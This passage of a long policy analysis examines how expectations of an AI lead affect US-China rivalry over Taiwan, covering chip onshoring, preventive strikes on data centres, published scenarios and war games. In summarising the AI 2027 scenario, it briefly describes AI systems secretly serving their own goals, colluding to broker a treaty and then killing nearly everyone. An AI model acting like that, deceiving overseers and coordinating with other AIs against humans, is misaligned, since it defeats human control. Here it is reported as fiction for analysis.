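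Export controls are harder to dismiss than speeches because they cost American companies sales. Qingyuan attributes them to geopolitics, accusing "certain countries" of turning AI into a security issue and splitting the industry's supply chain. Chinese leaders could draw the more worrying conclusion that Washington accepts the lost sales because it expects AI to bring dominance. They would then have reason to fear American behaviour even if they doubted that AI would have this effect, since a government that thinks it is about to dominate may take larger risks. Washington's willingness to consider selling H200 chips to China in 2026 weakens that conclusion. Strict enforcement of the new limits on rented compute would strengthen it, particularly if Chinese models then fell visibly behind.

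Direct talks might correct some of these misreadings. ChinaTechNews reports that the two governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's account of the meeting is short and adds few details.

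### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi's advisers tell him about AGI, or whether he believes them. The PLA could be far more alarmed in its classified assessments than in its journals, and some computing projects may be secret. Editors and censors shape what is published in China, so an idea may be missing from the press only because it is sensitive.

A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence would have good reason not to say so, because admitting it would show Washington that its export controls were working and where to press harder. The lack of Chinese statements about a decisive AI advantage is therefore weaker evidence that leaders don't expect one than the same silence would be in the United States, where officials debate the question in public.

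Changes in Beijing's behaviour would be better evidence of what it expects than another essay. If it stopped companies from publishing their best models, moved chips from commercial users to one or two laboratories, or began blocking foreign AGI forecasts, it would be acting as though it expected a decisive race. Outsiders would notice almost at once if companies stopped releasing open models, but they might miss a transfer of chips for months.

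## How would an expected AI lead change Washington's choices over Taiwan?

As long as American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, an expected AI lead gives Washington good reason to prevent or delay a war over the island. It gives Washington less reason to fight if deterrence fails, because an invasion would probably stop Taiwan's chip factories whatever American forces did. The US government is trying to end this dependence. If it succeeds, the United States may be better able to defend Taiwan but have less to gain by doing so. Some American analysts have also begun to ask when the United States should use force to stop China from building AGI first.

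### Why the AI race raises Taiwan's value

Taiwanese officials make this argument most directly. The day after Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington, a senior Taiwanese diplomat said that arming the island, which supplies the world with semiconductors, was in America's national interest, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Hsiao's view that AI has made Taiwan more important to Washington supports this.

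The US government gives chips less weight. Kavanagh's Brookings Institution paper, *A strategy for staying out*, quotes the 2025 National Security Strategy, which mentions Taiwan's dominance of chip production but says the island matters "mostly because" it gives access to the Second Island Chain, a line of Pacific islands that includes Guam. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, said at his confirmation hearing that Taiwan was "very important" but not an "existential" interest.

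American forces might save Taiwan from an invasion, but they would be unlikely to save its chip factories from missiles, power cuts and the flight of engineers. Beijing could notice that chips, while a good reason for Washington to threaten intervention, give it little reason to follow through once an invasion has begun. In a blockade the factories would still be standing, so the US Navy could restore chip shipments by breaking it. The AI race therefore probably strengthens the American commitment against a blockade more than against an invasion, though Washington has other reasons to resist both.

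### Moving chip production home

American officials have set targets for making more chips at home. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told NewsNation that he wanted the United States to make half of the chips Americans need and Taiwan to make the other half. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taipei had never agreed to this. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Lutnick said the aim was to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain there. Cheng called that "impossible" the next month. The Trump administration has also put a 25 percent tariff on advanced AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Trump calls Taiwan arms deal a “negotiating chip”*.

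The targets exceed industry forecasts. Trump has said the United States will have half of the chip business by 2029, but Kavanagh cites industry estimates that it will have about 30 percent of the most advanced production by 2032.

Lutnick argued that the policy would help Taiwan's defence, because the United States could hardly protect the island while relying on it for the chips it would need to do so. His argument is reasonable, since a long war would use up weapons full of electronics. But the policy would also leave the United States with less to lose if Taiwan fell.

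Kavanagh, an analyst at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, wants Washington to use the new factories to get out of its commitment. Kavanagh argues that a war could kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and turn nuclear, and that the United States could live with Chinese control of Taiwan. Losing TSMC would be a serious blow, but American companies own the intellectual property and software behind the most advanced chips, so the United States could probably recover faster than China. Washington should therefore declare that it will not fight for the island, though it might still provide intelligence and logistics. Kavanagh proposes five steps:

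1. Move American forces away from China's coast. Most of those on Okinawa would go to northern Japan, Guam and other islands, and the 500 military trainers in Taiwan would go home.
2. Strengthen Japan and the Philippines so that they can defend themselves.
3. Make Taiwan responsible for its own defence, while continuing to sell it suitable weapons.
4. Speed up chip production in the United States and allied countries, and stockpile older chips to cover shortages.
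5. Improve relations with Beijing and encourage it to seek a political settlement.

The fourth step depends on China delaying an attack. Kavanagh thinks China has reason to wait because it still needs TSMC too, and that this gives the United States "a narrow window" to build factories. That window could be narrower than Kavanagh hopes if Chinese regulators impose a ban they are considering on the use of foreign chip factories.

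The AI race is a larger problem for this plan. A 30 percent share in 2032 might keep most of the American economy going. But if AGI arrives before then, the United States could lose Taiwan's chips in the years when compute matters most. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can accept Kavanagh's timetable much more easily than someone who expects it in 2028.

It is not certain that new American factories would weaken the commitment to Taiwan. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act eight years before TSMC existed, so the commitment does not rest on chips alone. A better American military might also make up for a smaller stake. Suppose Washington values Taiwan's chips at 50 and everything else about the island at 50. Intervening costs 40 on the same scale and raises the chance of keeping Taiwan out of Beijing's hands by 50 percentage points. (The numbers are invented, and an invasion would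 really cost more to fight than a blockade.)

| Case | Stake that American forces could save | Rise in chance of success | Value of intervening | Is it worth the cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade now | 100 | 50 points | 50 | Yes |
| Invasion that ruins the factories | 50 | 50 points | 25 | No |
| Blockade after onshoring cuts the chip stake to 20 | 70 | 50 points | 35 | No |
| The same blockade, with AI-enabled American forces | 70 | 65 points | 45.5 | Yes |

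With these numbers, onshoring alone would lead Washington to decide against breaking a blockade, and a military edge from AI would reverse that decision. If the factories open before AI improves American forces, Washington could therefore have several years with less reason to defend Taiwan and no easier way to do it.

### Playing for time

A country that expects to be far stronger in a few years should usually avoid a war now. In the earlier stock-and-flow example, the American lead in compute grew over two years of peace and shrank over two years of war. Delay would also give Washington time to build chip factories and refill its missile stocks.

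No senior American official has publicly given an expected AI lead as the reason for restraint over Taiwan. But Mazarr observes that US officials and AI company leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and people who believe that have strong reason to be patient. Kavanagh also advises patience, without relying on an AI lead, and suggests that Washington could offer lower tariffs, access to American technology, or a statement that it opposes Taiwan's independence to persuade Beijing to wait.

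The two aims are hard to combine. If Washington included advanced chips in its offer of technology, it would give away part of the lead that made waiting attractive, but if it withheld them, it would have less to offer.

A strategy of delay also depends on Beijing waiting. If American leaders want to wait because they expect AI to make them much stronger, Chinese leaders who believe the same forecast should want to act sooner. Both sides can be patient only if they expect different outcomes or if neither expects a sudden change. One of these conditions seems to hold for now. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

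### Using force to stay ahead

Analysts other than those who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction now also discuss American attacks on Chinese AI projects. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It recommends that officials rehearse when and how to step in to block a Chinese AGI, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first.

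If a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, brought China close to AGI or gave it AGI first, Stokes thinks the US government should consider diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could come before China had finished building the system. Stokes does not go as far as recommending an attack, but wants agencies to work out beforehand what intelligence would justify one, which sites they would hit and with what weapons, and how likely the strikes would be to start a general war.

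Those conditions do not hold while American companies lead, so an expected lead should make this kind of attack less likely. The danger would come if Washington suddenly learned that its expectation was wrong. Burdette and Demelash find that states may be readier to fight for an AGI monopoly than to prevent one, but this concerns a different danger, in which the United States already has AGI and attacks to keep China from catching up.

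William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objects that the United States would be risking war with a nuclear power over how China might use its data centres in future. CNAS's own analysis also makes a strike harder to justify. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which it sometimes could not do at a reasonable cost. It adds that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. If CNAS is right, an American president would be risking nuclear war without knowing whether China was close to AGI or how much difference AGI would make.

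The military gains from an AI lead may also be smaller than a frightened government would assume. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt under pressure, so even a perfect intelligence would struggle to give one great power an easy victory over another. Policymakers who accepted this would have much less reason to attack preventively.

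Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a rival that is bidding for total power. But the same argument would also justify Chinese sabotage of an American bid for dominance, and the United States currently leads in AI.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a game-theoretic model to show how the United States and China could end up attacking each other. Both would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. That result follows from the model's payoffs, and real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to hold back. The paper's later versions add repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce.

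How officials define AGI could affect their choice as much as the evidence does. In a series of RAND exercises on the US government's response to AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. During those procedures, someone might also point out that the intelligence was weak. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warned in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that belief in a permanent advantage could make preemptive war more tempting, and called talk of bombing data centres irresponsible.

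Stokes's conditions leave out one restraint on Washington, American AI's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan. If American missiles hit data centres in China, Beijing could retaliate against those factories. Moving production to the United States would make American AI less vulnerable to Chinese coercion, but would also remove one reason for an American president not to strike first.

### RAND's "AGI Rideout"

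Frelinger and Mueller argue that the AI race is dangerous largely because governments expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options as it can for a world with advanced AI. Their strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, calls for defences against a rival's military AI and an AI industry that can survive attack.

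If the United States were prepared to withstand a Chinese AI breakthrough, it would have less need to strike, because a breakthrough would be serious but would not end its power. It would also be a less tempting target. Preparing in this way fits well with making chips at home, since Taiwan's factories are the part of the American AI industry that Washington can do least to protect.

Its main weakness is that it may depend on AI's military effects arriving slowly. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), argues that if AGI could improve itself very quickly, a country might survive the first shock and still fall too far behind to catch up. The objection is fair, but a preventive attack would be no more likely to succeed. Resilience would still help a country that had fallen behind, because its rival would gain less by attacking.

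### What followed the 2026 summits

Trump's conduct towards Xi in 2026 looks more like an attempt to delay a confrontation than to prepare for one, although he has not given AI as the reason. The Next Web reported that after the two met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the Americans understood its position and did not "support or accept" Taiwan moving towards independence.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 17 May that some of Trump's advisers came home from the trip fearing China might target Taiwan within five years. One adviser, whom NDTV quotes from the Axios story, said the trip had made it much more likely that Taiwan would be "on the table" in that time, and that the chip supply chain "won't be anywhere close to self-sufficiency" by then. Axios' *Taiwan soldiers on through Xi's threats and Trump's ambivalence* (2026) reported no visible panic in Taipei, where officials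 kept asking for arms while stressing Taiwan's own defence industry.

Two analysts in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026) rejected the fear of an invasion within five years. Adam Savit of the America First Policy Institute thought an invasion unlikely because the landing would be difficult and failure would be dangerous for the Communist Party. Brandon Weichert dismissed the report as an attempt to influence American opinion, and thought China would prefer a blockade to an invasion anyway. The advisers were anonymous and offered no evidence of a Chinese plan, and "on the table" could mean a negotiation as easily as an attack. Their remark is more informative about Washington, because it shows that at least one person close to Trump judged the danger partly by how long the United States would need Taiwan's chips.

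Before the September summit, Beijing reportedly warned that it would call off the meeting if Washington approved the $14 billion arms package (*Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). The package stayed on hold and the meeting went ahead. The Associated Press's *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026) reports that Trump played down the sale to Xi as one of many, and that Xi pressed him to oppose Taiwan's independence. Trump also asked whether China would like to buy American weapons, an offer the White House treated as a joke (Finley, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, 2026). ABC News reported that in Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump the United States must "keep doing the right thing" over Taiwan. The word "keep" suggests that Beijing liked how Washington was handling Taiwan.

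Practical support for Taiwan has held up better than the summits suggest. Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, report that an earlier $11 billion arms package is going ahead, and that Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16V fighters in October and November. Over the summer, the American mission in Taipei published a photograph of the two coast guards on a joint patrol, something Washington would normally keep quiet about. Taiwan is still waiting for almost $30 billion of American weapons. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence specialist, attributes the delay more to manufacturing limits than to politics, because the United States is using some of the same missiles in the Iran war.

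### How Beijing could read each choice

Beijing has to judge American intentions from actions that could have several explanations, and almost any choice Washington makes could give Beijing a reason to wait or to hurry.

| American choice | Reading that favours waiting | Reading that favours acting sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chip production home | Washington will soon care less about Taiwan. | China is about to lose its hold over American AI. |
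| Holding back arms | Pressure and summits are working. | Taiwan is weak and Washington may not fight. |
| Speeding up arms and drones | An attack would fail. | An attack will be harder once they arrive. |
| Withdrawing American forces | Unification may come without a war. | Nobody will stop an attack. |
| Protecting AI data centres | Washington expects to be attacked and wants to survive. | Washington is preparing for a war or a bid for dominance. |
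| Planning strikes on Chinese AI | China should avoid alarming Washington. | China should hit American AI first. |

Kavanagh accepts that a US withdrawal could tempt Beijing to take Taiwan, or drive Taipei to seek nuclear weapons, which would almost certainly provoke a Chinese attack. But she expects withdrawal to make Beijing more patient overall, because Chinese leaders would no longer fear that unification was becoming impossible. An invasion would also remain difficult even without the US Navy opposing it. This argument is plausible if Beijing mainly fears losing Taiwan for good, but much less so if American power is one of the main things deterring Xi. US intelligence agencies list American intervention among the risks he weighs.

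To limit the danger, Kavanagh would move the forces before announcing the policy. But Chinese satellites would show ships and aircraft leaving Okinawa long before any announcement, so there would still be a period when Beijing knew that American support was ending and Taiwan had not yet replaced it. Allies would notice the departures too. Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) suggests that after the May summit, America's Asian partners may wonder whether Washington sees its alliances as strategic assets or bargaining chips.

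A policy meant to deter an attack can suggest to Beijing that its opportunity is closing if Washington announces the policy years before it takes effect. Beijing can infer from a target of half the chip business by 2029 roughly when its leverage over American AI will shrink, and from a long list of undelivered weapons when Taiwan will be harder to attack. Neither the target nor the undelivered weapons protect anyone in the meantime. Washington could reduce the problem by buying weapons that arrive quickly and publicising them after delivery, but it cannot hide the construction of a chip factory. If Beijing mainly wants the island, the chip targets give it reason to wait until America is less interested in Taiwan, but if it mainly wants to slow American AI, they give it reason to act before the factories open. The first aim looks much stronger at present, so onshoring probably gives Beijing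 more reason to wait than to attack.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that if rivals see American AI as a severe threat, they may take extreme preventive action, even if AI could never shift the balance of power as much as they fear. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If Washington did this while protecting data centres, the protection might look less like preparation for war. Planning strikes on Chinese AI would undermine the message, at least if Beijing found out.

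A promise of this kind faces the commitment problem, because a future president with much stronger forces could break it. It also leaves the dispute over Taiwan unresolved, since Washington could honestly promise not to threaten China's survival and still intend to use AI to sink an invasion fleet. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so to reassure Chinese leaders who feared losing the island permanently, Washington would also have to persuade them that it would not use an AI lead to make Taiwan independent.

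## How do scenario writers and war games combine the two timelines?

Scenario writers mostly decide whether there will be a war over Taiwan before they start writing. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI race tempts Beijing to attack Taiwan, but Beijing never does. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a story posted on LessWrong in reply, China invades and the war stops AI well short of superintelligence. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two futures, neither with a war. War games leave more open because the players choose what to do. In one series, the players running China often targeted Taiwan's chip factories. Such choices are useful evidence of how leaders might reason, but they don't reliably show how likely a war is.

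| | Kokotajlo and colleagues | *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a conflict | Fear of losing the AI race, though no attack follows | A shortage of compute, which hurries an invasion China had already planned | Nothing |
| When, relative to AI | Beijing weighs an attack in 2026 and again in August 2027, months before superintelligence | Late 2026, before superhuman AI | Transformative AI arrives by 2028, in peacetime |
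| What happens to chips | Taiwan keeps supplying American companies | TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory | Production grows, and export controls decide how much China gets |
| Who gains | The United States at first, and in one ending only the AI | China gets the island, but nobody gets the factory | The United States in one future, China in the other |
| Modelling choice | A war would be about AI | War interrupts AI | No war, by assumption |

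### Why no attack follows in *AI 2027*

Beijing twice considers attacking Taiwan in the story. In 2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it in smuggled Taiwanese chips, and its best AI lab is six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China's leader starts merging the country's AI research into a single project. Other Party members discuss more extreme measures: "A blockade of Taiwan? A full invasion?" The story leaves that question open and turns to China's intelligence agencies, which plan to steal OpenBrain's best model and succeed in early 2027.

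By August 2027 China is only two months behind, but the gap is growing. Its AI makes its research ten times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. American security officers have caught China's last spy. Doves in Beijing suggest another theft, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Beijing also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

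Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say in this passage why the hawks lose the argument, but their schedule suggests that a blockade begun in August would come too late. American data centres could keep growing for some months on chips already shipped. At 25 times the normal rate, OpenBrain would make about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in four months, and in the story the rate doubles to 50 times normal in September. By November its AI can quickly teach itself to outdo the best human experts in any field. Beijing had a better chance in 2026, when a long interruption could still have mattered, but stealing the model was easier then and much less dangerous than a blockade.

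Whether the scenario avoids a war therefore depends on how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it plausible that the progress they describe for 2027 would happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, that year of progress would take five years, long enough for a loss of chips to hurt American companies badly, and the hawks would have a much better argument.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, says he thinks a country on course to get superintelligence second has "a strong incentive to flip the gameboard". His example is strikes on American data centres, which fit this schedule because they would destroy chips already in use. In the story, the Pentagon draws up a similar plan against Chinese data centres. Alexander thinks that in the best case, the same fear could lead to a deal.

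The story's later months are harder to reconcile with the theory of preventive war. In November 2027, China's leader understands that American AI could soon bring down his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. A declining nuclear power faces a huge and sudden loss, and its rival will not bargain. Yet in the ending where the race continues, both countries build up their armed forces and neither attacks. Their AI systems, which by then secretly serve their own goals, would rather cooperate than fight. They arrange a treaty between the two countries in 2029, and the AI that replaces them kills nearly everyone in 2030. Perhaps Beijing had no attack that would have worked, but the story would be more convincing if it showed Chinese leaders reaching that conclusion.

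### An invasion that stops the race

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* and changes the politics. A trade war grows into a depression in 2025. By early 2026 American companies have lost most of their supply of Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain makes do with scavenged ones. China, whose chips are mostly old or smuggled, can't keep up even with a slow-moving OpenBrain.

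In one scenario, China invades in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports so little from Taiwan that many politicians no longer care much about the island. The invasion is quick and mostly successful, but TSMC's engineers wreck their factory before China can take it. The United States and China both start building huge replacements, which will take more than four years to finish. By the end of 2027, AI progress has slowed drastically. The author calls the story optimistic partly as a joke, and admits that much of it is horrific.

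In this story, AI changes the date of the invasion but not the reason for it, much as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest it might. The American reaction also illustrates the worry that Washington might lose interest in Taiwan once chip production moves to the United States and it no longer depends on the island. But the story relied on a collapse in trade to reach that point by 2026. In reality, the AI boom increased demand for Taiwan's chips, and China had not invaded by early December.

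The war is only half of the reason AI stalls in the story. The other half is the author's assumption that copies of an AI model think too much alike. In early 2027 a Chinese laboratory has a model slightly better than its best human researcher, and new research suggests that AI could still become about 100 times more efficient. Thousands of copies of such a model might achieve much of that on existing chips, but because they think alike, together they are worth about ten extremely fast colleagues and make research only three times as fast. Without that assumption, the same invasion might delay superintelligence by much less. The story stops at the end of 2027, several years before the new factories are due to open, so it leaves open whether researchers reach superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 with the chips they have.

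A war that slowed AI could make the outcome worse. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another LessWrong post, imagines a Chinese victory over Taiwan combined with a crash in American AI. One commenter asks Kokotajlo's team to revise its compute forecast to account for the United States losing access to Taiwan's chips, which might leave the two countries with about equal compute. Neither could then risk pausing to repair an AI that had developed dangerous goals. In the less bleak ending of *AI 2027*, the American project has time for such repairs, and it has more compute than its Chinese rival. The objection is a good one if a war would make the two countries' compute equal, but that would probably take years, or much faster growth in Chinese chip production than most analysts expect.

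### Anthropic's two futures without a war

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026 to argue for tighter export controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. In the scenario it prefers, Washington has taken both steps and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has nothing comparable to the 2028 American systems until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Washington has done too little. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour.

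The paper mentions Taiwan only as one of the democracies whose companies supply chips and chipmaking equipment. It comes closest to discussing war when it describes the American advantage in its preferred future as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". That could well be true once the advantage exists, but the difficulty is the period before then. Anthropic describes 2026 as a brief opportunity for democracies to lock in their lead. Chinese officials who believed this would conclude that they had about two years before falling far behind, and for most of that time American companies would still depend on Taiwan.

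Anthropic also expects governments to put some new AI capabilities into military use within weeks. If that is right, power could shift too fast for bargaining to keep up, and Powell's theory predicts a risk of war in those conditions. But the paper objects to calling the competition a "race", because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. Leaders who agreed would have less reason to gamble on a war to avoid coming second.

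The paper treats a close contest as dangerous, because companies that fear losing will release models without enough testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Katzke and Futerman thought a close contest might help keep China from attacking. Both claims could be true, in which case a larger American lead would make AI safer and a war more likely. Anthropic doesn't consider this trade-off. It sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in the future it recommends. In that future, China responds to stricter controls only by trying to smuggle chips and access them abroad. It never uses force, so the scenario can't test whether the policy would provoke an attack.

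### A deal that lasts until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the agreement as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the people behind the plan, as wanting to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

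A slower transition should reduce the pressure for preventive war, but it would also leave more time for a war over Taiwan to start for other reasons. At the 4 percent yearly rate of war from the earlier example, the chance of a war before superintelligence is about 11 percent if it arrives at the start of 2030 and about 41 percent if it arrives at the start of 2040. If the better relations behind such a deal halved the yearly rate, the 2040 figure would fall to about 23 percent. That is still higher than 11 percent, though people might well accept the added risk in exchange for safer AI.

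The agreement would also have to survive any crisis over Taiwan. Neither government could verify what was happening in the other's data centres without the other's cooperation, and a blockade could suddenly end that cooperation. The AI Futures Project concluded in November that the intelligence explosion would probably begin in 2027, which would leave much less time to negotiate a deal than *AI 2040* assumed.

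### A scenario that starts from politics

Defence analysts tend to begin with the Taiwan dispute. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, from the London think tank IISS, sets out three scenarios and compares the conditions in each as Beijing might see them.

| | Blockade (2027) | Full-scale invasion | Missile and air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the United States intervene? | Probably | Yes | Perhaps not |
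| Conditions in China | Economic growth, but a political transition | Political uncertainty | Close to achieving the "Chinese dream" |
| Other countries | Hedging between the two | Lean towards Washington | Lean towards Beijing |
| Military balance | Favours neither clearly | Favours neither clearly, but China accepts more risk | Clearly favours China |

China launches its largest attack, an invasion, when conditions are worst for it. It expects the United States to fight, other countries are siding with Washington, and politics at home is uncertain. When everything favours China, it chooses strikes instead. China appears to invade because its opportunity is disappearing, and to use strikes to exploit a new one.

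AI could be added to any of these scenarios without causing the war. An American lead in AI would fit into the invasion scenario as one more sign that time was running out. Chinese progress in military AI would fit into the strike scenario. In the blockade, which IISS calls "The Unexpected Crisis", AI might affect only what happened afterwards, when American companies ran short of chips. Neither *AI 2027* nor Anthropic's paper includes a war of this kind.

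### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. Some teams ran the American and Chinese governments, and others ran companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent.

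Each turn represents two years.

1. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its AI research among different projects. It may keep its choices secret.
2. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions at once. This depends on the facilitator's judgement, on dice, and on each team's budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Hard power mostly means armed force.
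3. Research takes teams up through four levels of technology. The highest is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
4. New technologies and hostile actions can lower global stability, which starts at seven out of ten and can be down to two or three by the fourth turn.

A team that deploys the most advanced AI usually has to roll a die at the end to see whether the AI is safe. In almost every game, the facilitator offered such a team the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and none took it.

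### What players did about Taiwan

In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in the Chinese team's actions on Taiwan, and the team invaded to take over TSMC's factories. American and other Western companies then progressed much more slowly than before, because they could get chips only from factories outside Taiwan. In some games China got the factories working again and increased its own compute. Disruptions usually slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the world less stable. In one example China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, and the American response increased instability even though the fighting didn't spread.

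Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that Taiwan comes up often but usually doesn't determine how a game ends. Their assumptions about chips favor China in one respect, since captured factories would be very hard to restart. The games were also set up with TSMC's Arizona factories starting production in 2026 or 2027, which is later than chipmaking actually began there but probably a little too early for finishing the chips in the United States.

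Theft was far more common than invasion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of AI models or research secrets among the things they saw most often across all games. In *AI 2027*, too, Chinese spies are at work while the hawks are still talking about a blockade. Theft makes sense for a country that is behind, since an invasion would only cut off its rival's future chips. A good American defence against spying would remove that easier option and might make Chinese players, or Chinese leaders, more interested in force.

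Attacks became more likely near the end of a game. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, often starting with a cyber operation. The Americans also did this when they were losing. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. War never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and made the survivors hurry.

The facilitators say these games made them considerably more worried about a war over AI. They now think a good outcome often requires a treaty guaranteeing that governments on both sides will survive, whichever side builds the technology first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Taiwan would be an obstacle to such a treaty because China doesn't accept that the island is sovereign.

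### Two Moonshots

In Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, participants meet as advisers to the American president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its latest system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

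The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. To speed up American AI, they often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and considered letting companies use sensitive or even classified data. According to Predd and colleagues, participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

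RAND's published summary does not mention Taiwan, which may have more to do with the exercise than with the participants. The crisis begins with a Chinese research programme and a request from an American company, so participants would naturally ask how fast China can go and what Washington should do for its own industry. Intelligence Rising gives the Chinese team an army and makes compute one of the resources it competes for, and Taiwan comes up repeatedly. The comparison is rough because the two exercises differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a game's opening situation strongly influences what its players discuss.

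The six runs still provide evidence about how participants reasoned. Participants faced the same scenario but made different recommendations. Their beliefs about the value of being first seem to explain a good part of the differences, as the theory of preventive war would predict. The exercise doesn't show how many real officials hold those beliefs, or what Chinese officials would do with the same information.

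### Why a third of games is not a one-in-three chance

The figure from Intelligence Rising is uncertain even as a description of the games. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in a report form after 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games count as the most recent. If there were 12, and the Chinese team acted this way in four, a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 14 to 61 percent for the underlying rate among similar players. More games would narrow the range, but the result would still apply only to such players under those rules.

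The players were far from a random sample, and even further from being representative of Chinese leaders. Facilitators found most groups by word of mouth. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Of the 35 games held in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China. Most players were American or European, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that players who feel confident in a role may still play it inaccurately. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president.

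A bigger problem is that players start out knowing that the game is about transformative AI, which will probably arrive before the game ends and matter enormously. These expectations would make a preventive war tempting, but there is little public evidence that China's real leaders share them.

The rules then make chips unusually important. Teams need research capacity to progress, which depends partly on compute, and AI decides much of the result. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected, to make players think about rapid progress, though real progress later caught up. However, a player who orders an invasion doesn't have to explain the casualties to anyone or risk losing control of a country. The consequences end with the game, so a desperate final move is much less risky for a player than it would be for Xi. A real Chinese government would also care about taking Taiwan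 for its own sake, and a game about AI leaves little room for that motive.

These biases don't all make war more likely in the games. Players tended to portray China as steady and responsible about AI safety, perhaps because many of them cared about safety themselves. If the real Chinese government is more willing to take risks, the games could understate the danger. The games also give little idea of how often war might start for reasons unrelated to AI.

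Even if the one-third figure were exactly right, it would apply only to a world like the game's, in which Chinese leaders expected transformative AI soon and thought chips would decide who got it. If the real world had a 15 percent chance of becoming like that, the probability of an attack by this route would be about 5 percent. With a 60 percent chance, it would be 20 percent. The games provide no evidence about which chance is closer to the truth, because every game starts in that world. Other routes to war would add to either figure.

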